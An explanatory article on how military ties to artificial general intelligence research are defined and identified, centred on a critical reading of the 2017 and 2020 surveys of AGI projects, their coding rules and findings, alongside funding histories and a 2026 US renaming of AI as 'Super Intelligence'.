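# Military involvement in research on artificial general intelligence: how it is identified and how it has changed

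## What counts as military involvement in artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains. Armed forces have paid for research into thinking machines since the 1950s, and some now buy general-purpose models from the companies that make them. It is harder to say whether any military is trying to obtain AGI itself, partly because the answer depends on how AGI and involvement are defined.

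### General and narrow AI

Most AI is narrow, meaning it works in one field or on one set of tasks. A common example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) point out in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess, and perhaps at multiplication, but at nothing else.

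The usual candidate for AGI today is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. One such model can draft a contract, correct software and explain a blood test. The most capable general-purpose models of a given time are called frontier models. These models are not narrow in the way that Deep Blue was. Researchers still dispute whether they are AGI, partly because researchers mean different things by "general".

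Pei Wang, an AI researcher who has kept an online introduction to the field for almost twenty years, distinguishes several meanings of "general" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Some people call a system general if it can solve every problem that humans can solve, and by that standard language models look like the right approach. Others require it to solve every problem that a computer could solve in principle. This definition is mathematically exact, but AIXI, the design that best fits it, cannot run on any real machine. Wang's own project, NARS, uses a looser definition, under which a general system can attempt any problem that someone can represent to it, with no guarantee of success. Nobody in the field has proposed a machine that solves everything, though critics often attack that idea.

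AI companies prefer more practical tests. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging", which matches an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman". They rated the chatbots of the day "Emerging". Other definitions use economic thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

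The choice of definition strongly affects which military ties count as involvement in AGI. For example, an army that buys ten thousand chatbot subscriptions has bought AGI under the DeepMind scheme, though only the emerging kind. Under METR's working definition, it has bought AGI only if the chatbot can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months. Fitzgerald and colleagues set no such bar, since in their usage an AI can be general without being very sophisticated. AI that far exceeds human intelligence across most domains has a separate name, superintelligence. Wang holds that, without a consensus on the definition, any announcement that AGI has arrived is a personal opinion.

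An early definition of artificial general intelligence explicitly includes military work. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for construction of objects molecule by molecule. The paper describes AI systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Its examples include organising a mine, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Under this definition, the systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

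Gubrud cared about generality because of its military consequences. In his account, people limited weapons development during the Cold War because they got tired, made mistakes, went home in the evening and sometimes resisted being sent into senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit, giving a state an arms industry and a fighting force that could go into action "without delay or resistance". Narrow AI could speed up parts of this, but people would still have to do every job it couldn't.

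The term "AGI" reached the research field independently of Gubrud's paper, as Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* describes. Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book under the working title "Real AI" and asked friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use some years later. Gubrud's paper is therefore evidence that one analyst expected AGI to matter in war, but not that a military started the field.

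### Four kinds of involvement

A military can fund research, buy or use models that someone else has made, plan for AGI, or build it. News about "military AGI" often fails to distinguish between these activities, though they can have little in common.

Suppose a navy gives university psychologists $400,000 to study how sailors divide their attention among several screens. The psychologists implement their theory in a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of how a mind perceives, remembers, learns and decides. The navy has then funded research that many people would count as work on AGI. It may never run the software, and it may not know or care that some people see cognitive architectures as a way to reach general intelligence.

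An air force that pays for 20,000 staff accounts on a commercial chatbot, so that clerks can summarise maintenance logs, is buying a product that the company designed for civilian customers and would have made anyway. Although the contract is good evidence that the air force finds general-purpose AI useful, it does little to show that the air force had any say in the research.

A defence ministry might also assign six officials to spend a year planning how to respond if a rival announces AGI, without funding any laboratory. Armies plan for many wars they do not want to fight, so an outsider cannot infer from the existence of such an office whether its officials want AGI, fear it, or think it improbable but too serious to ignore.

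An army would be building artificial general intelligence if, for example, it hired 300 engineers, filled a data centre with chips and trained a model intended to do any job a staff officer can do. The military would set the goal and direct the work. People usually picture this when they hear of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a name taken from the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

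Evidence that an army is building AGI would also show that it pays for research and, presumably, that it has done some planning. But a state can award grants, buy subscriptions and write strategy papers without having a programme to build AGI. A lack of evidence for one kind of involvement is also only weak evidence against the others. A ministry that gives nothing to AGI researchers may still be a large customer of AI companies, and a secret programme might leave no public grants.

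Real contracts can be harder to classify than these examples. A company might take military money to adapt its model for secret work, which is partly a purchase and partly research. The safest course is to find out what the money paid for and claim no more than that.

General enthusiasm for AI is even weaker evidence. By 2020, China had announced a plan to become a world leader in AI, and Russian president Vladimir Putin had called AI "the future". Fitzgerald and colleagues judged that such statements appeared to refer mainly to narrow AI. They also noted that a series of AI events sponsored by the Obama White House had avoided any association with AGI.

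### Military money before AGI had a name

Funding for research is the oldest of these ties, although AI did not begin as a military project. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field. The organisers' aim was general, since they started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The military also funded early AI research. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, the Air Force paid for almost all of the work on the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J.C. Shaw that proved theorems in mathematical logic. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program.

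Military involvement in AI research changed in scale in 1962, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at times called ARPA) opened an office for information processing. DARPA funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. From the 1960s through the 1990s, it provided most of the American support for AI research. J.C.R. Licklider, who directed the office, argued that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to receive information and give orders. Although DARPA had this military reason to fund AI, the research was largely open-ended. The National Research Council found that for the first ten to fifteen years, leading researchers could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts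 Institute of Technology, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

That freedom did not last. ARPA began to cut its AI funding in the early 1970s, once it was clear that the pioneers had promised more than they could deliver, according to an essay in Technology's Stories, a publication on the history of technology. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when DARPA committed $1 billion over a planned ten years to the Strategic Computing Initiative. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, list its three intended products: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage battles at sea. The initiative still aimed to "create machine intelligence", and DARPA hoped that the three applications would interest the armed services in the underlying research.

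Wang describes how mainstream AI moved during the 1970s and 1980s from general-purpose systems to particular problems, partly because the original goal had proved so hard. Researchers who wanted to return to that goal began to organise under the name AGI in the 2000s. Goertzel's book appeared in 2006, and about 40 people attended a workshop on AGI that year. A conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Many members of this small community regarded AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from the specialised work that had come to be called AI. Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, progressed rapidly after 2012, and big companies began to describe their results as steps towards AGI. The term now covers work by a modest academic community and by some of the richest firms in the world, so a search for military ties has to include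 both.

### Why people track the link

Much of the interest in these ties comes from an argument about what a state could do with AGI. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which software as capable as skilled humans would design still better software and so set off technological change too fast for people to supervise. Shulman worried that nations would compete to build AGI for "unchallenged economic and military dominance", a phrase that Fitzgerald and colleagues quote.

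Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described how advanced AI might give one state military dominance. In their account, the advantage comes mainly from faster research rather than from drones and other automated weapons, because a state that lags slightly in drones can still deter its rivals with older weapons, including nuclear ones. If one government had sole use of advanced AI for a few months and it made research, for example, twenty times faster, a rival six months behind would be ten years behind in technology. The leader might then be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely. Gaps of six months or more between capable states have happened before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union took until 1949 even with the help of spies. A government that accepted the argument would have reason to push AI research hard, to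 keep the resulting systems under its own control, and perhaps to accept a serious risk of accident.

This argument assumes that the intelligence explosion is fast and stays in one country for a while. If progress is gradual, or if methods leak within weeks, a lead of a few months gives much less of an advantage. Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology, doubted that any nation would ever gain so large an advantage, and thought most of the same reasoning applied to advanced AI. Gubrud still expected an arms race, because each state would fear that a rival might pull ahead. This version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it depends only on states having that fear.

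Specialists disagree about the military stakes of AGI. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the American government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical and treats the security framing as part of the hype. It argues that talk of an arms race makes AI developers look like strategic assets, justifies enormous investment and helps companies shape the rules that govern them, even though it is doubtful whether AGI is feasible at all.

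Part of Shulman's worry can be checked. If states were pursuing AGI for military dominance, armed forces should be backing at least some of the projects trying to build it. Baum (2017) therefore recorded each project's military connections, among other traits, in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and Fitzgerald and colleagues did so again in 2020. The researchers knew that states classify much of their military research, but thought the public data were still worth examining.

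## How are military ties found in public sources?

Both surveys of AGI projects come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. The researchers used only public sources, such as papers, project websites and press articles. They first listed AGI projects and then looked up the same seven traits of each one, including its military connections, so they could find military ties only in projects on that list.

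### Finding the projects

For the 2017 survey, Baum started with 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists of projects, then searched Google and Google Scholar. For the 2020 update, Fitzgerald and colleagues read three more years of the journal and the proceedings. They also searched the company directory Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey.

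The new sources added many projects to the list. Of the 39 projects listed for the first time in 2020, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. Many of the 39 had existed in 2017, but Baum had not found them. The researchers therefore rebuilt the 2017 list with the new methods before comparing the two years, so that they could separate real change from better searching.

A search that begins with the AGI community's journal and conferences will favour people who use the term "AGI". It is more likely to miss a military laboratory working on the same problems under another name. It is also more likely to miss a project that publishes only in Chinese or Russian, since the researchers searched mainly in English.

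A project counted as active if it had shown any sign of activity in the previous three years, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. For the 2020 survey, that meant 2018 to 2020. The sign did not have to show research progress, because a project might do its research in private. A group that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020.

Fitzgerald and colleagues used the Internet Archive, which keeps old versions of web pages, to work out when projects had begun. They found six that were active in 2017 but became public only later, and from this they estimated that about six more might be active but not yet public in 2020. That estimate is reasonable for start-ups, which eventually want customers, but unreliable for military laboratories, which may never launch a website.

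The researchers' most consequential choice was to leave out groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless a group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. There were far too many such groups to examine individually, and including them would have produced the "unremarkable finding that there is a lot of active deep learning work". Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

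The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues included DeepMind and OpenAI because both said they were pursuing general intelligence. It would have left out a defence contractor that trained large neural networks on text and satellite images, however general its models were becoming, unless the contractor also said it wanted AGI. This exclusion would matter much more in a survey now, because today's language models are products of deep learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field would look substantially different from their picture of it.

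The researchers set aside another 39 projects whose profiles contained terms such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" but which showed little or no work on either. They thought some of these projects might be using the terms to attract attention, for example from search engines.

### Three codes and a broad rule

After listing the projects, the researchers used written evidence to assign each one to a category, which social scientists call coding. The codes for military connections were "yes", "no" and "unspecified". The researchers searched project websites and the wider internet for military keywords. They also read the acknowledgments in each project's recent papers, where scientists usually thank their funders by name, often because the grant requires it.

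A project got a "yes" if it was part of a military organisation, had received military money or had collaborated with a military in some other way. Any identifiable connection was enough, however small, even if it did not concern weapons or AGI. A navy grant for basic research on human memory counted the same as a contract to plan battles. Fitzgerald and colleagues defended this broad rule as more informative than a narrow one because few projects had any military tie at all. However, a "yes" shows only that there was some contact, and readers have to look up the evidence behind it to learn what kind.

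A single acknowledgment of the US Office of Naval Research could be enough for a "yes", but a "no" required the project to state that it did not collaborate with militaries. The researchers found this test workable only for certain smaller projects. They marked all remaining projects "unspecified", even those with many papers and no military acknowledgments.

This asymmetry is sensible because a search that finds no ties may have missed some. It means that at least as many projects have ties as were coded "yes", and that "unspecified" does not mean "no". Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that many of the unspecified projects had no military ties, since these projects did no military work and were not at the kind of institution, such as an American university, that tends to have them. This is plausible for the group as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a particular project has ties.

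The rule for "no" was looser in 2017, when Baum could also give that code after looking through an entire project and finding no military connection. The 2020 team dropped this option because scanning a whole project was too difficult. As a result, Animats, a small project that models AGI on animal intelligence, went from "no" to "unspecified", even though it had not become more secretive. Four military codes changed between the surveys, two because of the new rule and two because the projects had acquired military ties.

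Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged how much of this is interpretation and called their results one take on the field. They published their evidence and reasoning for each project, so readers can redo the coding.

### The rules applied to real projects

AERA, a Reykjavik University project led by Kristinn Thórisson, aims to understand the mind and build a practical AGI. It is one of only two projects marked "no" for military ties. The evidence is the ethics policy of its partner, the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, in which Thórisson criticises military AI. This is about the strongest evidence available for a "no", although it still comes from the project itself.

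The Human Brain Project is the other project coded "no". The European Commission committed $1 billion over ten years, starting in 2013, to this programme of neuroscience and brain simulation. Its website listed 140 participating institutions, too many for a small team to check, so the code is based on the project's funding terms instead. The project was part of Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme that restricted it to civil purposes.

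That is strong evidence of what the project's own budget was for, but it does not show whether any of the 140 institutions also took defence money for related work. The condition also could not prevent an army from using what the project published, a possibility that worried people in the project.

ACT-R, a cognitive architecture from Carnegie Mellon University, is a "yes" that began with a funding statement. A 2016 paper reported money from the Office of Naval Research. The ACT-R website also listed 110 collaborating institutions, including the Air Force Research Lab, the Army Research Lab and the US Military Academy. But the list included people who had since moved on to other things, and the researchers could not confirm any of the 110 as a current partner.

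The ACT-R entry therefore shows that the navy had paid for some of the research by 2016, but not that it was still paying in 2020. The researchers used the three-year rule to decide whether a project was active, and evidently did not apply it to military ties. LIDA, a model of the mind from the University of Memphis, has a "yes" because the US Navy had used and funded a past project called IDA, which handled "job distribution". The "yes" for Cyc, a decades-old effort to give computers common sense, refers to a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military, documented mainly in a 2005 paper. In these entries, "yes" means that the project has had a military tie at some time.

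Some suggestive evidence did not change a code. The researchers marked FLOWERS, a French project on how robots learn, "unspecified", although its recent papers named mainly civilian science foundations as funders. They did the same for HTM, a model of the human neocortex, although a student at the Air Force Institute of Technology had used it in a 2008 thesis. That seems right, since a student can use a published method without the inventor's help or knowledge. The researchers also marked a small company, Cognitive Science & Solutions, "unspecified", even though both its founders had served in the military and had recently written an article on AGI as a possible military technology.

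The treatment of parent companies is more debatable. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and a search of the US government's procurement database found extensive defence contracts with Google. Fitzgerald and colleagues nonetheless coded DeepMind as "unspecified", because the contracts appeared unrelated to DeepMind. They also recorded that DeepMind researchers had pledged in 2018 not to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge was not enough to code DeepMind as "no", because it did not rule out other military work.

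The same database listed no defence contracts for Facebook, and Facebook's project, CommAI, was also "unspecified". So whether a parent company had defence contracts did not determine whether its laboratory was marked "yes" or "no". OpenAI was also "unspecified".

For Soar, a cognitive architecture from the University of Michigan, the researchers treated a spin-off company, SoarTech, as part of the project. SoarTech's website heavily advertised military applications, so Soar was coded "yes". The reach of the "any connection" rule therefore depends on what the coder counts as part of a project. If the project had been defined as Google as a whole, its military contracts would have counted, because the rule covers ties unrelated to AGI.

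Treating DeepMind as separate from Google is harder to defend now that armed forces use DeepMind's own models. The Department of War names Google's Gemini, which DeepMind develops, on its AI office's website as one of the models available to its personnel. The separation was defensible in 2020, when the visible contracts were for other things.

### Contracts, budgets and grants

A survey can stop at the first good piece of evidence if its only aim is to establish whether a tie exists, but finding out how large the tie is and what it is for requires tracing the funding.

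Procurement databases are the natural place to start, because an entry proves that a government department signed a contract with a named supplier. It normally includes a date, an amount and a short description. But classified contracts are missing, and so are many indirect sales. If an air force buys chatbot accounts through a reseller, for example, the entry may name only the reseller. Searching by company can also make a tie look larger than it is, since the results for a firm as large as Google will mix AI with office software and cloud storage.

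Contract amounts also need careful reading. Suppose a defence ministry signs a five-year agreement with an AI company, with a ceiling of $100 million, and places a first order for $3 million. The ministry has committed itself to only $3 million and may never order anything else, but newspapers will probably report a $100 million contract. The figure to look for is the money obligated, meaning the amount the government has legally committed so far. The company may have received far less than that.

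A large contract from the Pentagon's AI office may also include very little that looks like AI research. In July 2026 the Pentagon awarded Accenture Federal Services an $821 million task order for its War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The work covers data operations, software tool integration, cybersecurity and a service desk.

Budget requests can be misread in the same way, on a larger scale. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2026 had, for the first time, a dedicated line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion. This figure does not show how much the American military spends on AI. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that the line covers drones, ground vehicles, ships and underwater systems as well as the software to support them. The share earmarked specifically for AI and automation was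 $200 million, or about 1.5%. Congress may also grant more or less than the department requests, and the department may not spend all of it.

Budget papers are more useful for noticing changes inside an organisation. MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* reports that the Pentagon's AI office planned to abolish its technology directorate. Budget documents had allotted the directorate more than $340 million for fiscal year 2024. It had already disappeared from the office's website. An official confirmed the cut but did not explain what would happen to the directorate's projects, so outsiders could not tell whether its research had ended or moved.

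Solicitations for research grants are the best public source on what a military research agency wants to learn, because the agency has to describe the problem before anyone can apply. They do not show who won the money or whether the research worked. Readers may also see AGI in a solicitation that never mentions it. Fitzgerald and colleagues discuss two DARPA programmes, µBRAIN and CREATE, which concern autonomous systems and neuromorphic computing, meaning hardware modelled on the brain. Neither programme mentioned developing AGI, but the researchers thought that both might be preliminary steps towards it. Nearly any advance in AI is a preliminary step in that sense, so such programmes provide very little evidence about whether DARPA wants AGI.

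Procurement notices, in which a military invites companies to offer a product or service, are closer to an actual purchase. They show that a unit has a particular need and is looking for a supplier, but the unit may cancel the notice or buy something quite different. Many notices only request information, and a company that answers one of these has not sold anything.

### Policies, announcements and appointments

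AI companies publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models. These policies are good evidence of what a company permits in general, and researchers can use archived copies to date a change to within days or weeks. They are poor evidence of who the customers are, because a company that bans weapons development may still sell to an army that wants help with its payroll, and a company that lifts a ban may have no military customers. Companies can also sign private contracts with defence ministries on terms that are stricter or looser than the public policy.

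A company's announcement is better evidence that a deal exists than of how important it is. The other side would normally contradict an invented deal, but suppliers want to impress investors and future customers, so a firm like SoarTech has good reason to stress military uses on its website. Other firms may say little, for instance because their engineers dislike defence work. Government announcements have similar limits. The Pentagon's page about Gemini shows that the department offers the model to its staff, but not how many of them use it, or whether they use it for planning operations or for routine office work.

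Career histories can also reveal ties. Cameron Stanley, who became head of the Pentagon's AI office in January 2026, had previously led national security work at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company. Stanley had also run Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, according to ExecutiveGov. An appointment like this shows that the two organisations know each other and probably understand each other's needs, but not that either directs the other's research. People who know a field tend to move between its main employers, so one would expect some to work at both organisations even without a special arrangement between them. Fitzgerald and colleagues were right not to give a company a "yes" for military ties because of its founders' service records.

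### Sanctions lists and leaks

The sources described so far depend on someone being willing to publish. Sanctions lists and leaks can expose ties that both sides would rather hide, but they are harder to check.

The US government publishes lists of foreign companies that it accuses of working with another country's armed forces. A listing proves only that the government made the accusation. The government may have secret intelligence to support the claim, or it may have weak evidence and an interest in hurting a competitor, and outsiders often cannot tell which. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. A US judge suspended the listing in March, finding that the evidence was weak, and the Pentagon soon removed the company. Because the lists include only foreign companies, they leave out American companies that supply the American military. Counting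 listed companies therefore cannot show which country's AI industry is closer to its armed forces.

Leaks have revealed important ties, including Google's work on Project Maven, which became public in 2018 because people inside the company talked to reporters. But leaked documents are usually fragments chosen by someone with a purpose, and some are forged. A slide that describes a programme may also be a proposal that a superior later rejected. Leaks are most useful when they lead researchers to a contract, a budget line or an official who confirms the information.

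### "Super Intelligence" as a search term

Nearly all of these methods involve searching for words, and the US government has changed one of the most important search terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The aim was to improve the technology's poor public image, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reproduces the order in full.

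In the order, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the legal definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have set. A program that predicts when a lorry's engine will fail is therefore now officially Super Intelligence, though nobody in the field would call it superintelligence, or even AGI.

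On 23 October the Marine Corps told its personnel to use the term in official writing, and explained that the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use would stay the same. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, created in December 2021, became the Department of War Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) carries the department's release, in which Stanley promises to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority.

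Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission stayed the same when its name changed. The office also kept its programmes, open solicitations and partnerships. In 2025 a defence official had described the goal as an "AI-first" push across the department, and in the November release it is an "SI-First" military. A reader without this background could easily take the new wording as an announcement that the Pentagon was building a machine cleverer than any human.

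The new term "Super Intelligence" makes keyword searches less reliable. A researcher looking for military work on superintelligence will now find many unrelated documents. For example, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts to help lay out the systems inside a planned attack submarine, the SSN(X), which is a narrow design problem. Searching only for "artificial intelligence" will also miss new documents that use the new term for ordinary AI.

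The change in terminology can especially distort counts over time. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies do not have to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants. A chart of how often each term occurs in Pentagon documents could therefore show a sharp fall in "AI" and a sharp rise in "superintelligence" after September 2026, even if no laboratory or programme had changed its work. The surveys' inclusion rules covered projects that were trying to build superintelligence, so anyone who repeats the surveys will have to screen out the official usage by hand.

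Spelling helps a little, since the official term is two words and researchers normally write it as one, but search engines often ignore the difference. It is safer to search for both terms, note the date and then read what the system is supposed to do. "Superintelligence" probably meant AI far beyond human ability when an American official wrote about it in 2024, but it probably means software in a Navy notice from late 2026.

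The meaning of "Super Intelligence" may change. Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities of the most advanced systems. If Congress adopts one, the term will mean something different in later documents than in those from autumn 2026.

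## What did the surveys of 2017 and 2020 find?

Both surveys found that few AGI projects had military ties. Of the 72 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues judged active in 2020, nine (12.5%) had an identifiable tie. For 2017 the number was ten, which is 22% or 14% of all projects, depending on the list used. These figures are out of date, since they describe the field before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

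Baum listed 45 projects in 2017, of which ten (22%) had military ties. Fitzgerald and colleagues later found another 25 that had been active that year. They could not identify a military tie at any of the 25, so the share fell to 14% (ten of 70).

| Projects covered | Total | Yes | No | Unspecified | Share coded "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum's list for 2017, under the 2017 rules | 45 | 10 | 4 | 31 | 22% |
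| Baum's list for 2017, under the 2020 rules | 45 | 10 | 2 | 33 | 22% |
| Longer list for 2017, under the 2020 rules | 70 | 10 | 2 | 58 | 14% |
| List for 2020, under the 2020 rules | 72 | 9 | 2 | 61 | 12.5% |

The top row is a reconstruction of Baum's original counts. Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded Baum's projects under their own rules and noted each code that changed, so one can undo the changes. They changed two projects, Animats and a Swedish reasoning project called Alice in Wonderland, from "no" to "unspecified". Changing them back gives Baum four projects without military ties and leaves the number with ties at ten.

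Fitzgerald and colleagues count ten projects with military ties in 2017 but name only nine: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. The tenth is almost certainly Cyc. It was on Baum's list, its best-known military contract had been reported in print by 2005, and the appendix codes it "yes" without noting any change since 2017. The totals also add up only if Cyc is included, since three of the ten projects had lapsed by 2020 and two others had gained ties, which leaves nine.

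### A decline of one project

The three projects that lapsed were DSO-CA, Icarus and SNePS. Gee Wah Ng, who led DSO-CA, had left Singapore's defence research agency for another part of the government. Pat Langley, who led Icarus at Stanford University, had become a professor in Auckland. Stuart Shapiro, whose publications on SNePS go back to 1969, had retired from the State University of New York at Buffalo. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the general loss of academic projects mainly to departures like these. The lapses are poor evidence that armed forces were losing interest in AGI, because a project that depends on one professor can end even if it is well funded.

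The two projects that gained military ties were the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence (RCBII), both part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, neither had them until after 2017. But the evidence for the ties is one article and one research paper, both from 2018. Scientists usually start working together well before they publish, so one or both ties may already have existed in 2017. If both did, the count fell from twelve to nine.

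Of Baum's 45 projects, 33 were still active in 2020. Seven of these had military ties in 2017 and nine had them in 2020, so the share among these projects rose from 21% to 27%. The share in the field as a whole fell slightly, because three projects with ties had closed and Fitzgerald and colleagues identified no ties at any of the 15 projects that had started since. They called the decline small compared with the effect of their new search methods.

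The decline is also small compared with the uncertainty about which projects had military ties. The 2020 survey coded 61 of its 72 projects "unspecified". The true share was 12.5% if none of the 61 had a military tie and 97% if all of them did. The upper figure is not a serious estimate, since the 61 include Drayker, a Brazilian project with one visible member, and NDEYSS, a GitHub project about minds that live in software. But just two more ties in 2020 would have brought the share to 15% and turned the decline into an increase.

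Leaving out the unspecified projects would be worse. Nine of the remaining eleven (82%) had military ties, but that figure is high mostly because it was much easier for a project to be classified as a "yes" than a "no".

A count of projects also treats a hobby and a large laboratory as equals. The smallest projects in the survey took up less than one person's full working time, while the largest had over 100 full-time staff, as well as far more money and computing power. Fitzgerald and colleagues put each project in one of five size bands. Five of the nine projects with military ties were in the band for roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff, and three were in the band for 5 to 15. The China Brain Project was in the lowest band, for about five or fewer. Taken at face value, these bands give a total of between 90 and 200 people for all nine. (The researchers also considered funding and publications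 when they assigned the bands, so this is a rough sum.)

None of the nine projects with military ties was among the largest. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed four projects as large: Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI. They coded the Human Brain Project "no" for military ties and the other three "unspecified". If the survey missed a military tie at DeepMind, counting it would raise the share of projects with such ties by only 1.4 percentage points, but it might double the number of people working at them.

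### Where the researchers found ties

All nine projects with military ties in 2020 were on Baum's original list. The wider search added 39 projects, 29 of them at private companies, but none of these had an identifiable military connection.

Military ties were concentrated in American universities. Eight of the 72 projects were led from American universities, and six of those had military ties: ACT-R, CLARION, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma and Soar. The other two, NARS and ANSNA, both came from Pei Wang's team at Temple University. Among the 45 projects at companies, only Cyc and Soar had ties, and Soar was partly a university project. In 2020, only the United States and China led projects with military ties.

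The contrast between universities and companies is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. The coders relied partly on the acknowledgments in research papers, which tend to name a university's military funders. A start-up that sold a prototype to an air force would have no similar reason to disclose the sale. The surveys are therefore better evidence that military money was common in one part of academia than that it was rare in companies.

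The nine cases are not independent. Paul Rosenbloom, who leads Sigma, had earlier helped to lead Soar, and researchers had combined ACT-R and Leabra in a model called SAL. The two Chinese projects had the same parent organisation and worked with the same military institute. Colleagues this close can easily share their experience of applying to a particular funder.

These were also some of the best-known projects in their field. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba, Avella Gonzalez and Tsotsos, 2016) combined 17 sources, mostly surveys and online catalogues, into a list of 195 cognitive architectures. Most appeared in only a few of the sources, but a small group appeared in many, including ACT-R, Soar, CLARION, Icarus, EPIC, RCS and LIDA. Baum counted five of those seven as active AGI projects in 2017 (EPIC and RCS seem to have ended by then), and all five had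 military ties. So although only 14% of the projects active in 2017 had military ties, most of the famous cognitive architectures of the day had military funders.

The military also funded related work that Fitzgerald and colleagues considered but excluded. C-BRIC, a brain-inspired computing centre spanning ten American universities, has DARPA funding and a five-year budget of $27 million. It aims to make self-flying drones and personal robots possible. The researchers excluded it because it did not explicitly pursue AGI. They excluded IBM's TrueNorth, a brain-like computer chip developed with DARPA's support, because it is hardware. Adding C-BRIC alone would have made the 2020 result ten projects out of 73, or 13.7%.

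Other military-funded projects were missing because they had ended. Shruti, a University of California, Berkeley model of fast, reflex-like reasoning, received navy and army money and was active from 1996 to 2007. DARPA helped fund Dav and SAIL, two robots at Michigan State University that were meant to learn as children do. If military support for general AI did decline, much of the decline may have come before the first survey in 2017.

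### What the university grants paid for

Most of the American academic projects with military ties build cognitive architectures. According to Kotseruba and colleagues, the ultimate goal of such research is human-level AI, but only a handful of architectures, including Soar, ACT-R and LIDA, pursue AGI. Some architectures store knowledge as if-then rules, others use networks of simple units that work in parallel, somewhat like neurons, and many combine the two. Rules suit planning and logical reasoning but work poorly in a changing environment. Networks are more flexible, but it is harder to see what knowledge they contain.

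Researchers judge architectures that come from psychology by whether they think as people do, so they accept errors that people typically make too. ACT-R, which John Anderson leads at Carnegie Mellon University, is both a theory of human cognition and software for simulating it. A navy could use such a program to predict when a tired sonar operator will miss a signal, and a psychologist could use it to test a theory of memory. The Office of Naval Research has supported ACT-R, but an acknowledgment of that support at the end of a paper does not show which purpose the navy had in mind.

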